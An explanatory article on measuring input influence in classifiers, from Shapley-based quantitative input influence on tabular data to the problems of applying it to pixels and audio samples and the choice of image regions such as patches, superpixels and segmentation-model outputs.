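# Measuring what influences deep networks that take images or speech as input

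## Measuring the influence of named inputs

Input influence is the change in a chosen property of a system's output when someone deliberately changes one or more inputs and leaves the rest alone. Researchers and auditors use it to explain automated decisions, for example to find out why a lender's software refused an applicant or whether a hiring program relies on gender. It is easiest to measure when each input is a named attribute, such as age or income. Many systems that people now want to explain instead take photographs or recordings, in the form of long lists of unnamed numbers. The methods for explaining those systems build on ideas that computer scientists developed for tables of personal data.

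### Networks, images and recordings

A deep network is a long chain of simple calculations, arranged in layers of units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function whose graph is not a straight line. The result, called the unit's activation, goes to the next layer. According to Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, the network is trained by comparing its predictions with the right answers and adjusting the weights throughout the layers to shrink the difference. Nobody chooses the weights by hand, and looking at them reveals very little about why the network gave a particular answer.

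A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. For example, one in the lecture notes *First Approaches for Image Classification* takes a picture of a cat and assigns probabilities to four labels: cat, dog, hat and mug. To do this, a network first computes a raw number for each class, called the class score or logit. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. With only two classes, scores of 2 for cat and 0 for dog become probabilities of 88% and 12%. Explanations often concern the score rather than the probability. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain the score of one class in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs.

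A computer represents a picture as a grid of pixels. Each pixel of a colour picture holds three whole numbers between 0 and 255, for the intensity of red, green and blue. The cat picture in the lecture notes measures 248 by 400 pixels, so the classifier receives 297,600 numbers.

Digital audio is a series of samples, each measuring the sound wave's height at one instant. The textbook chapter *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives 8,000 samples a second as sufficient for telephone speech and 16,000 as a common rate for microphones. Some speech networks take these samples directly. Others start from a spectrogram, a grid of the sound's energy at each frequency and moment. A typical speech recogniser, as described in the same textbook's chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), receives a new column of the grid every 10 milliseconds,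 with 80 frequency bands in each column, which makes 8,000 numbers for one second of speech.

### Replacing one input at random

Tables of personal data are much smaller, and every column has a heading. Datta, Datta and colleagues (2015) proposed an early measure for such data in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*. It counts how often changing one attribute, with all others held fixed, changes the decision. They tried a version of it on Google's advertising, using simulated users who differed in gender, age and language. The largest influence they found for any single ad was the effect of language on a Spanish-language ad, which Google showed only to browsers set to Spanish. This result was sensible, but the measure ignored how common each kind of person is and could not handle attributes that matter only in combination.

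Two members of that group and a third researcher dealt with both problems a year later. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, start from a quantity of interest, Q, which is the property of the system's behaviour that needs explaining. It might be the share of women whom a hiring program approves. Let X be a person drawn from the population, with all of his or her attributes. The influence of input i is then

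ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X with input i replaced by an independent random draw).

The replacement for input i comes from the values that input takes in the population. In practice, an analyst takes each record in the dataset, replaces the value of input i with its value in another record picked at random, runs the system again and compares the results. The analyst needs the dataset and a copy of the system that accepts any input, but does not need to know how the system works inside.

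The running example is a moving company that uses a classifier to help choose whom to hire. The inputs are age, gender, weight-lifting ability, marital status and education, and in this population men can on average lift more than women. The classifier approves 20% of the women. An analyst replaces the gender field in every woman's record with a random value, and the approval rate stays at 20%, so gender has an influence of 0.20 − 0.20 = 0. The analyst then restores gender and randomises lifting ability, and the hiring of women rises by 20%. The women's lifting scores had been holding their approval rate down. Under the formula, the influence of lifting ability is negative because the approval rate went up after the replacement. Whether gender or lifting ability influences the decisions matters legally in the United States, where an employer may be able to defend a lifting requirement as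 a business necessity.

Drawing each woman's gender value independently of her lifting score separates the effect of gender from that of lifting ability. Her lifting score stays the same, so if the decision changes, the change in the gender field caused it. Comparing men's and women's approval rates could not separate the two effects, because the men and women in the records differ in lifting ability as well as gender.

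Filling in a missing value with one that fits the rest of the record can give credit to an input the function never uses, as *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows. Suppose a function takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns the first. In the data, the two inputs are always equal and each value occurs half the time, so the average output is 1/2. Now hold only the second input at 1 and fill in the first with a value that fits. That value must be 1, so the output rises to 1 and the second input appears to matter. If the first input is instead drawn independently of the second, the average stays at 1/2 and the second input gets no credit.

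Janzing and his co-authors also separate a person's real attribute from the field that the machine takes as input. Overwriting the gender field tests only how the machine uses that field, since it changes neither the person's gender nor its effects on their life. The analyst therefore needs no theory of how gender and strength affect each other in the world. However, some of the altered records may not describe any real person.

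Datta and colleagues tested the measure on two classifiers, one that predicted income from US census data and one that predicted arrests from a survey of young people. They trained each classifier once with gender as an input and once without it. Ordinary measures of association barely changed. For the simplest income classifier, the correlation between gender and the prediction was 0.218 with gender as an input and 0.215 without it, since other inputs carry much of the same information. The influence of gender fell from 0.036 to 0. An input that the classifier doesn't receive has zero influence by definition, so the comparison is stronger evidence against correlation than for the new measure. A second experiment was a harder test. They assigned people to ZIP codes at random and made the classifier reject every member of a protected group in a growing fraction of those codes. The measured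 influence of gender rose almost linearly with the amount of discrimination they had added.

### One person, a group, or a gap between groups

The same formula serves for quite different questions, depending on what the analyst puts in the place of Q.

For one person's outcome, Q is the probability that the system gives that person a positive decision. A variant uses the decision the person actually received, so an input's influence is the probability that randomising it would change that decision. One individual report concerns a 23-year-old, "Mr. X", whom the census classifier put in the low-income class despite capital gains of $14,344. His marital status, family relationship and education contributed most to that result. Without the report, he might well suspect that his ethnicity or country of origin was responsible, because only 2.1% of people in that data with capital gains above $10,000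 have low incomes.

For a group, Q is the share of its members who receive a positive decision, as with the women at the moving company. An auditor who suspects discrimination may prefer a third quantity, the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions. In the census classifier, marital status had more influence than sex on the difference between men's and women's rates. Deleting the sex column would therefore have left the main source of the gap in place. Datta and colleagues leave others to decide whether this use of marital status is legally and morally acceptable.

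### Sets of inputs and the Shapley value

Changing one input at a time can miss the influence of inputs that act together. Suppose a classifier approves only people who are both old and rich, and it rejects someone who is young and poor. Randomising age alone doesn't change the decision, because the person is still poor, and randomising income alone doesn't either, because the person is still young. Both inputs would score zero, although together they determine the decision. This happens with real classifiers too. Datta and colleagues examined 19,537 people in the census data, and for more than half of them, no single input had any influence on the outcome.

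The remedy is to randomise several inputs at once. The influence of a set S, written v(S), is the change in Q when the analyst replaces all the inputs in S with values drawn jointly from the population. The marginal influence of an input i on S is the amount it adds, v(S with i) − v(S). This amount depends on which inputs are already in S, so a report that gives one number per input needs some way of averaging across sets.

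Datta and colleagues chose the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the earnings of a group among its members. Imagine the inputs joining the set one by one in a random order. The Shapley value of input i is the amount it adds on joining, averaged over all possible orders. For n inputs the formula is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

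where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S have joined before i.

For the classifier that approves only people who are both old and rich, suppose that half the population is old, half is rich, and age and income are independent. Let v(S) be the probability that randomising the inputs in S changes the decision. For the young and poor applicant, v(age) = 0, v(income) = 0 and v(both) = 1/4, because a quarter of random replacements are both old and rich. Each input adds 0 if it is randomised first and 1/4 if it is randomised second, so its Shapley value, the average over the two orders, is 1/8.

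The result is less even for an applicant who is old and poor. Randomising income alone overturns the rejection half the time, so v(income) = 1/2, while v(age) = 0 and v(both) = 1/4 as before.

| Order of joining | Age adds | Income adds |
|---|---|---|
| Age, then income | 0 | 1/4 |
| Income, then age | −1/4 | 1/2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −1/8 | 3/8 |

Income accounts for the rejection. Age has a negative value because this applicant's age favoured approval, and randomising it can only remove that advantage. The two values add up to 1/4, which is the influence of both inputs together.

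Three conditions recommend the method. The values always add up in this way, two inputs that add the same amount to every set get the same value, and an input that adds more to every set in one system than in another gets a higher value in the first. Datta and colleagues cite a theorem that only the Shapley value meets all three. The theorem is about averaging and takes v as given, but Sarpong and Commey think that defining v is often the most consequential choice in the procedure.

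The calculation is also slow. *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (2017) attributes this to two steps, estimating the influence of each set and then averaging over the sets. Twenty inputs form more than a million sets, and with more inputs than that, analysts generally have to sample. Even with sampling, Datta and colleagues needed about 7 seconds to explain one person's outcome for their fastest classifier and 42 minutes for their slowest.

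### What the definition leaves open

An influence score means little unless its user knows which choices went into it. The first choice is the quantity of interest, such as one person's outcome or the gap in outcomes between two groups. A man who learns that marital status decided his own case may still not know what drives the gap between men and women.

The analyst must also choose the unit of intervention, which is what gets changed as a whole in one test. Datta and colleagues do not list this choice, and they hardly needed to for a table of personal data, because its columns serve as the units.

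The analyst must then choose a value to replace each input removed. A random draw from the population helps explain why an outcome differs from the usual one. To find out why one applicant succeeded where another failed, Datta and colleagues suggest substituting the other applicant's values. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes a similar comparison for banks' forecasting models, in which each input is switched from its value in one run to its value in the next and Shapley values are used to divide up the change in the forecast. The choice of replacement can change how much credit each input gets. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a system that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If the replacement values are 0 and 0, each input gets half the credit. If they are 1 and 0, the second input gets all of it, since it is the only one that changes.

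The remaining choice is aggregation, or how to combine many tests into one score. The Shapley value is the usual method, but there are alternatives, such as the Banzhaf index, which gives every set of the other inputs equal weight.

All of this assumes that the inputs mean something to the person reading the report. Datta and colleagues wrote at the end of their paper that they had "not considered situations where inputs do not have well understood semantics", and that such situations often arise in image recognition, speech recognition and automated video surveillance. A single input in these settings is one colour intensity or one reading of a sound wave, so a reader would learn almost nothing from a report that listed the influence of each.

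## Why the definition breaks down for pixels and audio samples

An analyst can apply the formula for input influence to a photograph by replacing one colour intensity at a time with the intensity at the same position in another photograph. The calculation works, but the results are hard to use. A picture has a great many inputs, most of them redundant, and replacing them one by one creates pictures unlike any the network was trained on. The same position can also show different things in different pictures. The attributes people ask about, such as gender, are not inputs. A small artificial example makes these problems easier to tell apart.

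### One patch, four answers

For example, a classifier might look at a patch of 100 pixels, each either bright or dark, and give a positive answer if at least 60 are bright. In the data, the patch is all bright half the time and all dark the other half. In the image at hand it is all bright, so the answer is positive. The influence of a set of pixels is the probability that resampling them changes this answer.

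Suppose the analyst resamples one pixel. It turns dark half the time, but the other 99 pixels stay bright and the classifier still fires, so the influence is 0. If the analyst resamples the whole patch jointly, by copying it from a random image in the data, the copy is all dark half the time and the influence is 0.5. If the analyst instead draws each of the 100 pixels independently, the patch turns into speckle with about 50 bright pixels. The chance of getting the 60 or more bright pixels that the classifier needs to fire is 0.028, so the influence is about 0.97.

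To compute the Shapley value, the analyst adds pixels to the resampled set one at a time in random order and draws their new values jointly. Half of these draws turn the whole set dark. With 40 pixels or fewer in the set, at least 60 bright ones remain outside it, so the answer cannot change. Adding the 41st pixel leaves only 59 bright ones outside, so the set's influence jumps from 0 to 0.5 and stays there. Each pixel has a 1 in 100 chance of being the 41st to join, so its Shapley value is 0.5/100 = 0.005.

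| What the analyst resamples | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 0 | Would the answer change if only this pixel were different? |
| The whole patch, jointly | 0.5 | How often would another patch from the data change the answer? |
| All 100 pixels, independently | 0.97 | How often would random speckle change the answer? |
| Sets of pixels, jointly, averaged over orders | 0.005 | What is one pixel's share of the 0.5? |

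All four results are correct. An engineer worried about a dead pixel in a camera needs the 0, and one worried about a noisy sensor may want something like the 0.97. Someone asking why the classifier fired on this image will probably want the 0.5, because it comes from comparing the bright patch with what the data usually contain. The 0.005 adds little to that explanation, since every pixel gets the same share.

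### Too many inputs, too much repetition

An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, contains 150,528 colour intensities, and one second of speech at a common sampling rate contains 16,000 samples. The number of different sets that 150,528 inputs can form has more than 45,000 digits, so an analyst can test only a sample of them. If the influences add up to at most 1, the average influence of an intensity is below 0.000007. By a formula from Datta and colleagues, keeping the sampling error below that average 95% of the time requires about 42 billion tests for each intensity. The formula allows for the worst case, and fewer tests are often enough, but the influences to be measured are still tiny.

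Individual pixels have minute effects partly because images are redundant. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) searched photographs for a smallest set of pixels that preserves the network's answer when everything else is masked. The sets they found averaged between 3% and 5% of the image, and the set for a picture of a ladybug covered less than 1%. The search is approximate, so even smaller sets may exist.

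One picture usually contains several sufficient sets, so the other 95% can still play a part. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, describe a picture of a cat in which the ears and nose are enough for the label "cat", but so are the tail and hind paws, or the front paws and fur. Covering the ears and nose doesn't change the label, because the tail and paws are still in view. A large, recognisable part of the animal can therefore have zero influence when the analyst removes it alone. Grouping pixels into bigger units cuts the number of inputs, but the analyst must still test the units in combination.

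Explaining an absence is harder still. Suppose a network examines a brain scan and answers "no tumour". A tumour could appear anywhere in the brain, so Chockler and Halpern regard all the pixels as equally important, and the pixels therefore cannot be ranked. They suggest using medical knowledge, if it provides a minimum size for tumours. A net of pixels spaced more closely than that size can then rule out a tumour if none of its pixels can belong to one, though no single pixel could do so.

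### Pictures that never occur

Replacing pixels independently almost always produces an unrealistic picture, whereas replacing one field in a personal record only sometimes produces an unrealistic applicant. The patch has 2^100 (about 10^30) possible patterns, but only two of them occur in the data. Joint resampling of the whole patch is the only procedure in the table that produces only those two.

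The data do not determine how a classifier treats the other patterns. A second classifier that fires at 40 bright pixels instead of 60 would agree with the first on every image in the data. It would also get the same influence for a single pixel and for the whole patch, and the same Shapley values. Independent resampling, however, gives 0.97 for the classifier with a threshold of 60 and about 0.02 for the other. Both figures accurately describe how the classifiers respond to speckle, but they would mislead anyone who took them as the importance of the patch in ordinary images. Speckled images are out of distribution, meaning that they are unlike the data a model was trained on, so its response to them reveals little about ordinary inputs.

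In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) object to common ways of removing part of an image, such as covering it with a grey mask or blurring it. They argue that these changes conflict with the process that produced the image, and that the network's function may not be well defined for the result. Chockler and colleagues, by contrast, overlaid photographs with patches of random colour and regard the results as valid images, since one object often hides part of another in real scenes. Their argument is more convincing for a solid block, which could pass for an object in the way, than for speckle. Experiments are needed to measure how much a particular fill distorts a network's answers.

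Choosing values that fit the rest of the image would avoid speckle, but it brings back the problem that Janzing and colleagues found in tabular data. A 101st pixel that always matched the patch would get the same Shapley value as the other 100, even if the classifier ignored it.

### Positions without a fixed meaning

In a table of personal data, the age column contains an age in every row, so Datta and colleagues can average an input's influence over a whole population and conclude, for example, that age matters more than education in a given system.

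The pixel in row 100 and column 80 might show a dog's eye in one photograph and grass in the next. Its average influence over a thousand photographs therefore describes a position in the grid, not dogs or grass. If dogs are equally likely to appear anywhere, average influence will tend to be similar across the grid, even if the network responds only to eyes.

Averaging can work when the pictures are aligned. *Explaining Machine Learning Models using Entropic Variable Projection* (2018) applies it to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each centred in a 28-by-28-pixel grid. The method measures how each pixel contributes to each digit over a whole test set, and the results form regions that correspond to parts of the digits. Pixels at the edges, which are blank, have no effect. The same approach might suit images from a fixed camera or medical scans aligned by software, but not ordinary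 photographs.

Audio samples are even less stable. At 16,000 samples a second, a 200-hertz tone repeats every 80 samples. If the recording starts 40 samples (2.5 milliseconds) later, every peak moves to where a trough was. A listener hears the same tone, but the samples have changed sign. A spectrogram only partly solves this problem, because each row always stands for the same band of frequencies, but a column stands only for a moment in one recording. An average along a row is therefore meaningful.

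### Attributes that are not inputs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a program that rates photographs of job applicants relies on gender. A photograph has no gender field to overwrite, so an auditor who applied the definition literally would report that gender had zero influence in every such program, including one that consistently rated women lower.

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) describes a causal chain in which concepts such as objects, background and lighting determine the image, and the image determines the classifier's output. A concept here is a property that a person can name and that many different arrangements of pixels can show. Gender comes before the image in this chain, so testing its influence requires a different image, obtained for instance by editing the face.

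A region of an image is not an attribute of a person, even when the region is well chosen. Hair, jaw, make-up and clothing all carry information about gender, and the same pixels also carry information about age and much else. Larger units, better fills and aligned pictures can reduce the other difficulties, but they do not solve this problem.

### Features are made of pixels

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, developed a theory of how attributes relate to pixels. Their running example is a black-and-white picture that may contain horizontal bars, vertical bars, both or neither. A bar is a complete row or column of black pixels. A viewer, human or not, sees the picture and then may or may not behave in a certain way. A horizontal bar makes the behaviour more likely. A hidden condition outside the picture also makes it more likely and causes vertical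 bars to appear. Both kinds of bar therefore predict the behaviour, but only the horizontal kind would affect it if drawn on a picture.

To define a cause of this kind in general, they consider an experimenter who replaces the picture and leaves the rest of the world alone. Pictures i and j belong to the same causal class if the behaviour is equally likely after either replacement:

P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j)).

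Here T is the behaviour, I is the picture, and "man" marks a deliberate manipulation rather than an observation. The visual cause is the variable whose value is the picture's class. It is a macro-variable, meaning its value depends on many smaller variables, here the pixels. In the example, its two values are "contains a horizontal bar" and "contains no horizontal bar".

According to Chalupka and his co-authors, pixels do not cause the features of an image but "constitute" them, as atoms constitute a table. If one thing causes another, we must be able to manipulate the two independently, at least to some extent, and nobody can add a bar to a picture without changing its pixels. The bar also explains more stably than the pixels do. Its effect is the same wherever it lies, while a black pixel matters only if the picture's only bar runs through it. Chalupka and his co-authors expect the theory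 to work equally well for sounds.

The theory does not by itself explain a trained network. A classifier's answer normally depends only on the picture, so two pictures fall into the same causal class exactly when the classifier gives them the same answer. The visual cause of the label "dog" is then whether the network labels the picture "dog", which is true but useless. In the patch example, the visual cause has a short description, "at least 60 bright pixels", because the classifier was simple.

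For a real network, someone has to find macro-variables that people can name and that match what the network computes. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) grants that explanations in terms of a network's smallest parts can be causally accurate, but people typically cannot understand the network's behaviour from them. It therefore gives conditions under which a simple model with a few macro-variables counts as a simplification of the detailed one. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) makes a similar division for images, with pixels as low-level variables and the objects or structure they depict as high-level ones.

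### Many pixel changes for one change of concept

When an explanation is about a macro-variable, an instruction such as "remove the beard" no longer specifies how to change the pixels. The analyst could paint in a bare chin, cover the beard with a scarf or blur it. All three remove the visible beard, but the network may respond differently to each.

Spirtes and Scheines illustrate this problem in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* with total cholesterol, which consists of LDL and HDL. In their example, LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. A person has a medium total if one kind is high and the other low. The probability of heart disease is 0.8 with high LDL and low HDL, but 0.1 with low LDL and high HDL. Setting total cholesterol to "medium" is therefore ambiguous, because it doesn't specify which combination results. The probability in the population as a whole is about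 0.48, so the same manipulation could raise or lower the risk.

A randomised trial would not reveal the ambiguity. If the trial used a drug that happened to leave HDL high, the measured probability would be 0.1, and the results would not show that another drug could have produced 0.8. Spirtes and Scheines consider it misleading to report only one such number. They prefer to give the whole range of effects or to answer "can't tell". The ambiguity does no harm if every way of making the change has the same effect. In a second version of the example, both routes to a medium total give a probability of 0.3, so the question "what does a medium total do?" has a definite answer.

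Setting the number of bright pixels in the patch to 60 can have a determinate or an indeterminate effect, depending on the classifier. There are more than 10^28 ways to do it, and the original classifier fires for all of them. Suppose a different classifier fires only if at least 40 of the 50 pixels in the left half are bright. It fires with 50 bright pixels on the left and 10 on the right, but not with 10 on the left and 50 on the right, so the effect of "60 bright pixels" is indeterminate. An analyst cannot tell in advance which kind of classifier a trained network resembles, so it makes sense to remove the beard in several ways and report the spread of results.

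### Three classes of change to an image

Atrey and her co-authors studied programs that learn to play video games from the images on the screen. The game draws each image from a game state, which is a record of where everything is. The researchers sorted changes to an image by whether the game state and the concept under study change along with the pixels.

| Class | Pixels | Game state | Concept | Example |
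|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | change | stays the same | stays the same | Adding noise that people can't see |
| Semantics-preserving | change | changes | stays the same | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | change | changes | changes | Moving the player to a new position |

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) is an early study of tiny changes to photographs that make a network misclassify them. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which people can hardly see, yet the network labelled the altered photographs in one set of examples "ostrich". When heavy random noise made handwritten digits almost unreadable, a network still classified 51% of them correctly, but much smaller changes designed for that network reduced its accuracy to 0%. The size of the effect on a network's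 output therefore doesn't show whether any concept in the picture has changed or whether the picture still looks the same.

Researchers can test an explanation based on concepts by changing the input while preserving its meaning. In the game Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a gap through the wall of bricks, called a tunnel, lets the ball reach the top rows. Atrey and her co-authors trained a program to play the game and made attribution maps, which score each pixel's importance to the program's output. One map showed high importance around the tunnel, which seemed to support a popular belief that such programs learn to aim at tunnels. The researchers then mirrored the wall of bricks. If the program had learned a general concept of a tunnel, the high importance should have moved with the tunnel. It did not, even when they also mirrored the ball and paddle.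 The program may still have learned something about tunnels in particular places, but the map did not support the general claim.

Such tests were rare at the time. The same researchers found 46 claims about the behaviour of game-playing programs in 11 papers that used attribution maps. Only three of the claims came with additional or more direct experimental evidence.

A "fat-hand" manipulation is meant to change one thing but unintentionally changes others that matter. Removing a beard from a photograph may also make the face look younger, so a change in the network's output could be due to either. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) shows how this can happen when concepts share pixels. One macro-variable counts the black pixels in the upper half of a picture and another counts those in the left half, so the top left quarter belongs to both. Changing pixels there to adjust one count will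 generally change the other, so the manipulations that fit the two-variable description set every pixel in both halves at once. Replacing the two counts with a single count for the combined area removes the problem, but the description then no longer distinguishes the halves.

Atrey and her co-authors could make clean changes because their version of the game let them set its state directly and then drew a new image from it. A photograph of a street or a face doesn't come with a state that researchers can edit.

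### The case for changing pixels anyway

Changing pixels is still a proper causal experiment. Pixels are the inputs to an image network, and the analyst has complete control over them, so overwriting a pixel in an image file is as well defined an intervention as overwriting the gender field in a table. The same is true of overwriting a sample in a recording.

Chockler and her co-authors defend pixel changes on similar grounds. They argue that a classifier works on data, not on what the image represents. Masking a pixel only breaks correlations in the data that come from the real world. No other pixel changes in response, because pixels do not cause one another. They accept that this assumption may fail for models that are meant to learn causes, including concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then use them to make the final prediction.

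Chockler and Halpern are less sure that pixels are independent. They imagine two pixels wired together so that turning one on turns the other off, and they conclude that good explanations will need to take such connections into account. However, the wiring is part of the device that makes the picture. Such connections matter when asking what would have happened if the scene had been different, since removing a dog from a street should also remove its shadow. But an analyst can still delete the dog's pixels, keep the shadow and record the network's output.

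*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) also assumes that pixels are independent, but makes an exception for tables and for spectral data, which record a signal's strength at different frequencies or wavelengths. That exception makes sense only for questions about the world, because in the computer a program can overwrite the age field without changing the income field, or one cell of a spectrogram without changing its neighbours.

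Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, 2024) distinguish explanations of a model from explanations of the world it describes. They accept that an analyst can always intervene on a model's inputs, but argue that the results help people understand the model only if the variables mean something to them. A wheel, a face or a spoken word can meet that condition, but a single pixel does not. An analyst can change a wheel or a word by overwriting its pixels or samples together, if there is some way to decide which ones belong to it.

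## Choosing what to change in an image

An analyst who wants to change the wheel in a photograph first has to decide which pixels to change together. This choice limits what the explanation can show. For example, covering a whole dog doesn't measure how much its ears alone influence the network's output.

The unit can also matter more than the formula that turns test results into scores. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, compared over 300 procedures on three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They gradually covered each picture twice, starting once with the least important pixels and once with the most important, and graded the explanation by the difference in the network's average confidence between the two runs. With one scoring formula, switching from square patches to regions grouped by colour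 raised the grade from 15.0% to 17.4%. With the colour regions, the grades for four of the five formulas tested were between 17.1% and 18.0%.

### Pixels and patches

Changing pixels one at a time doesn't require drawing boundaries in the image, but it rarely reveals anything about the picture's content. Even methods that search for many important pixels at once tend to produce scattered dots. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues call such explanations "jittery" in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021).

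Square patches are the simplest unit larger than a pixel. A 7-by-7 grid divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The grid is the same for every image, so an analyst cannot draw the boundaries to suit a favoured explanation.

Patches are a natural choice for vision transformers, because these networks cut a picture into square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, before combining information across tokens. The model ViT-B/32 uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so the 7-by-7 grid matches its tokens exactly, and covering one patch changes one token at the input. If the grid were shifted by half a patch horizontally and vertically, covering one patch could change four tokens.

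Objects do not line up with the grid, so one patch may contain half an ear and some of the lawn behind it. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) reports that this makes the maps coarse and misaligned. Pihlgren and Främling softened the edges of the covered patches and gave each pixel a weighted average of the scores of nearby patches. This improved the average grade for every formula, but the smoother map is still based on tests of only 49 patches.

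### Regions grouped by colour

A superpixel is a group of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. LIME, a method from 2016, made superpixels a standard unit for explaining image classifiers. It covers random sets of superpixels with a plain colour, runs the network on each altered image and fits a simple formula to the outputs. The formula adds up one number for each visible superpixel, and that number is the superpixel's importance score.

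SLIC, a common way to make superpixels, starts with centres spaced evenly across the picture. It assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels, and repeats these steps until little changes. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, give the distance between a pixel and a centre as

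D = √( d_c² + (d_s / S)² m² ),

where d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance across the picture, S is the initial spacing of the centres and m is a setting. A high m gives compact regions of similar size, while a low m lets them follow colour edges.

Schallner and colleagues also tested how much the procedure matters. They trained a network to detect malaria in pictures of blood cells and applied LIME to 85 infected cells the network had classified correctly. They compared LIME's top region with a hand-marked outline of the parasite by dividing the area the two shared by the area they covered together. The result was 0.52 with Quickshift, LIME's default procedure, and 0.89 after they tuned Quickshift to the task. SLIC reached 0.96, and Compact-Watershed, which grows regions of similar size from chosen starting points, reached 0.98.

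The network was the same throughout, so the differences came from the segmentation. However, the researchers had tuned the segmentation procedures to maximise overlap with the parasite, and the network may not have used the regions that match it. They also expect Compact-Watershed to do worse on large, uneven shapes.

Superpixels based on colour often don't match the objects in an image. A white dog may share a superpixel with the snow behind it, and a spotted dog may be split into several. *LIMEcraft* (2021) notes the first problem, and *O-Shap* finds both in superpixels made by SLIC.

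### Regions from segmentation models

A segmentation model outlines the things in a picture. Segment Anything, or SAM, is a general segmentation model that can outline everything visible or respond to a prompt such as a point or a phrase. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) used SAM in *Beyond Pixels* to supply regions for LIME. Their program drops regions smaller than 500 pixels, keeps the larger region where one lies inside another, and assigns leftover pixels to the nearest region. A user can then split an important region, such as a car, into its parts.

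One study used SAM to divide 100 photographs into about 21 regions each, and adjusted four older procedures to produce similar numbers. Covering the regions that LIME selected changed the network's answer for 72 photographs when SAM had divided them, and for 33 to 44 with the other procedures. Showing the network only the selected regions preserved its answer for 77 photographs with SAM and for 68 to 79 with the others. SAM had a clear advantage only in the first test, and part of that advantage may come from covering more of the picture, because its explanations were slightly less compact.

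Other evidence also favours SAM. In a controlled setting, *AttributionLab* (2023) found LIME much more faithful with SAM than with two older procedures. *ShapBPT* (2026) reports that SAM improves on Quickshift but is much slower, and argues that any division fixed in advance is still rigid.

In a study by Knab and colleagues, 87 participants rated explanations that used SAM's regions 4.16 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 for the next best procedure. Such ratings are weak evidence of faithfulness, because a cleanly outlined object looks convincing whether or not the network used all of it. If a network relied on a shadow, or on a texture that several objects share, object outlines would obscure this.

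### Regions fixed by an expert scheme

In some fields, specialists have already divided images into named parts. For example, an anatomical atlas assigns each position in an aligned brain scan to a structure. Unlike in ordinary photographs, each position then has a fixed meaning, so an analyst can compare the same region across patients.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, check whether a diagnostic network relies on signs of a patient's sex. They average each scan's attribution map within each atlas region and rank the regions. The regions' median ranks across all test scans form the network's profile. They compare this profile with those of two other networks, one trained for the same diagnosis on balanced data and one trained to predict sex. If the diagnostic network ranks regions much as the sex predictor does, it may be using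 sex as a shortcut. This evidence is only a correlation, and the atlas here only groups scores from an existing map. An analyst could also cover a whole atlas region and run the network again.

In *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off involved in using anatomical units on CT scans. Their network outlines lymph nodes and the spleen for planning radiotherapy. They explained its output for eight patients using whole organs, regular blocks, and blocks split along organ boundaries. Each explanation used about nine organs or, typically, several hundred blocks.

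The regular blocks often scored best when the researchers removed units in order of importance and tracked the output. Scores for whole organs were easier to interpret clinically and were particularly good at showing what led the network to mark tissue wrongly, but they could not show which part of an organ mattered. The organ scheme also left out the background, so nothing there could be scored.

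### One document, two rankings

Scanned documents show how far the choice of regions can change an explanation. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a network to sort scans into types such as invoices, budgets and forms. Many of the scans carry identification codes that reveal the type. Earlier studies had found that networks often rely on these codes, and that accuracy falls when the codes are obscured.

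Telnoff and colleagues used LIME twice to explain the same network's output on the same scan, with different regions each time. The identification code ranked first when the regions were boxes that text-recognition software had drawn around the text. When the regions were SLIC superpixels, the code did not stand out and the highlighted regions lay around it.

The same thing happened with other documents. When the researchers used text boxes, the code ranked first in 15 of 60 sampled documents. With SLIC, it was among the top five regions in only five of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. This comparison favours text boxes because it includes only documents in which they had found the code. Still, the earlier studies give independent reason to think that the codes matter.

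Telnoff and colleagues attribute the code's low rank to large superpixels that merge it with its background. Splitting the code can also lower its rank. Suppose, with invented numbers, that covering the whole code lowers the network's score by 0.6, but the network can recognise the code from any quarter of it. Covering a logo always lowers the score by 0.1. If one box surrounds the code, the code scores 0.6 and ranks first. Now suppose that the superpixels cut the code into quarters, and that the analyst covers each region at random half the time. Covering one quarter matters only when the other three are already covered, which happens one time in eight. Each quarter's average effect is therefore 0.6/8 = 0.075, and the logo ranks first.

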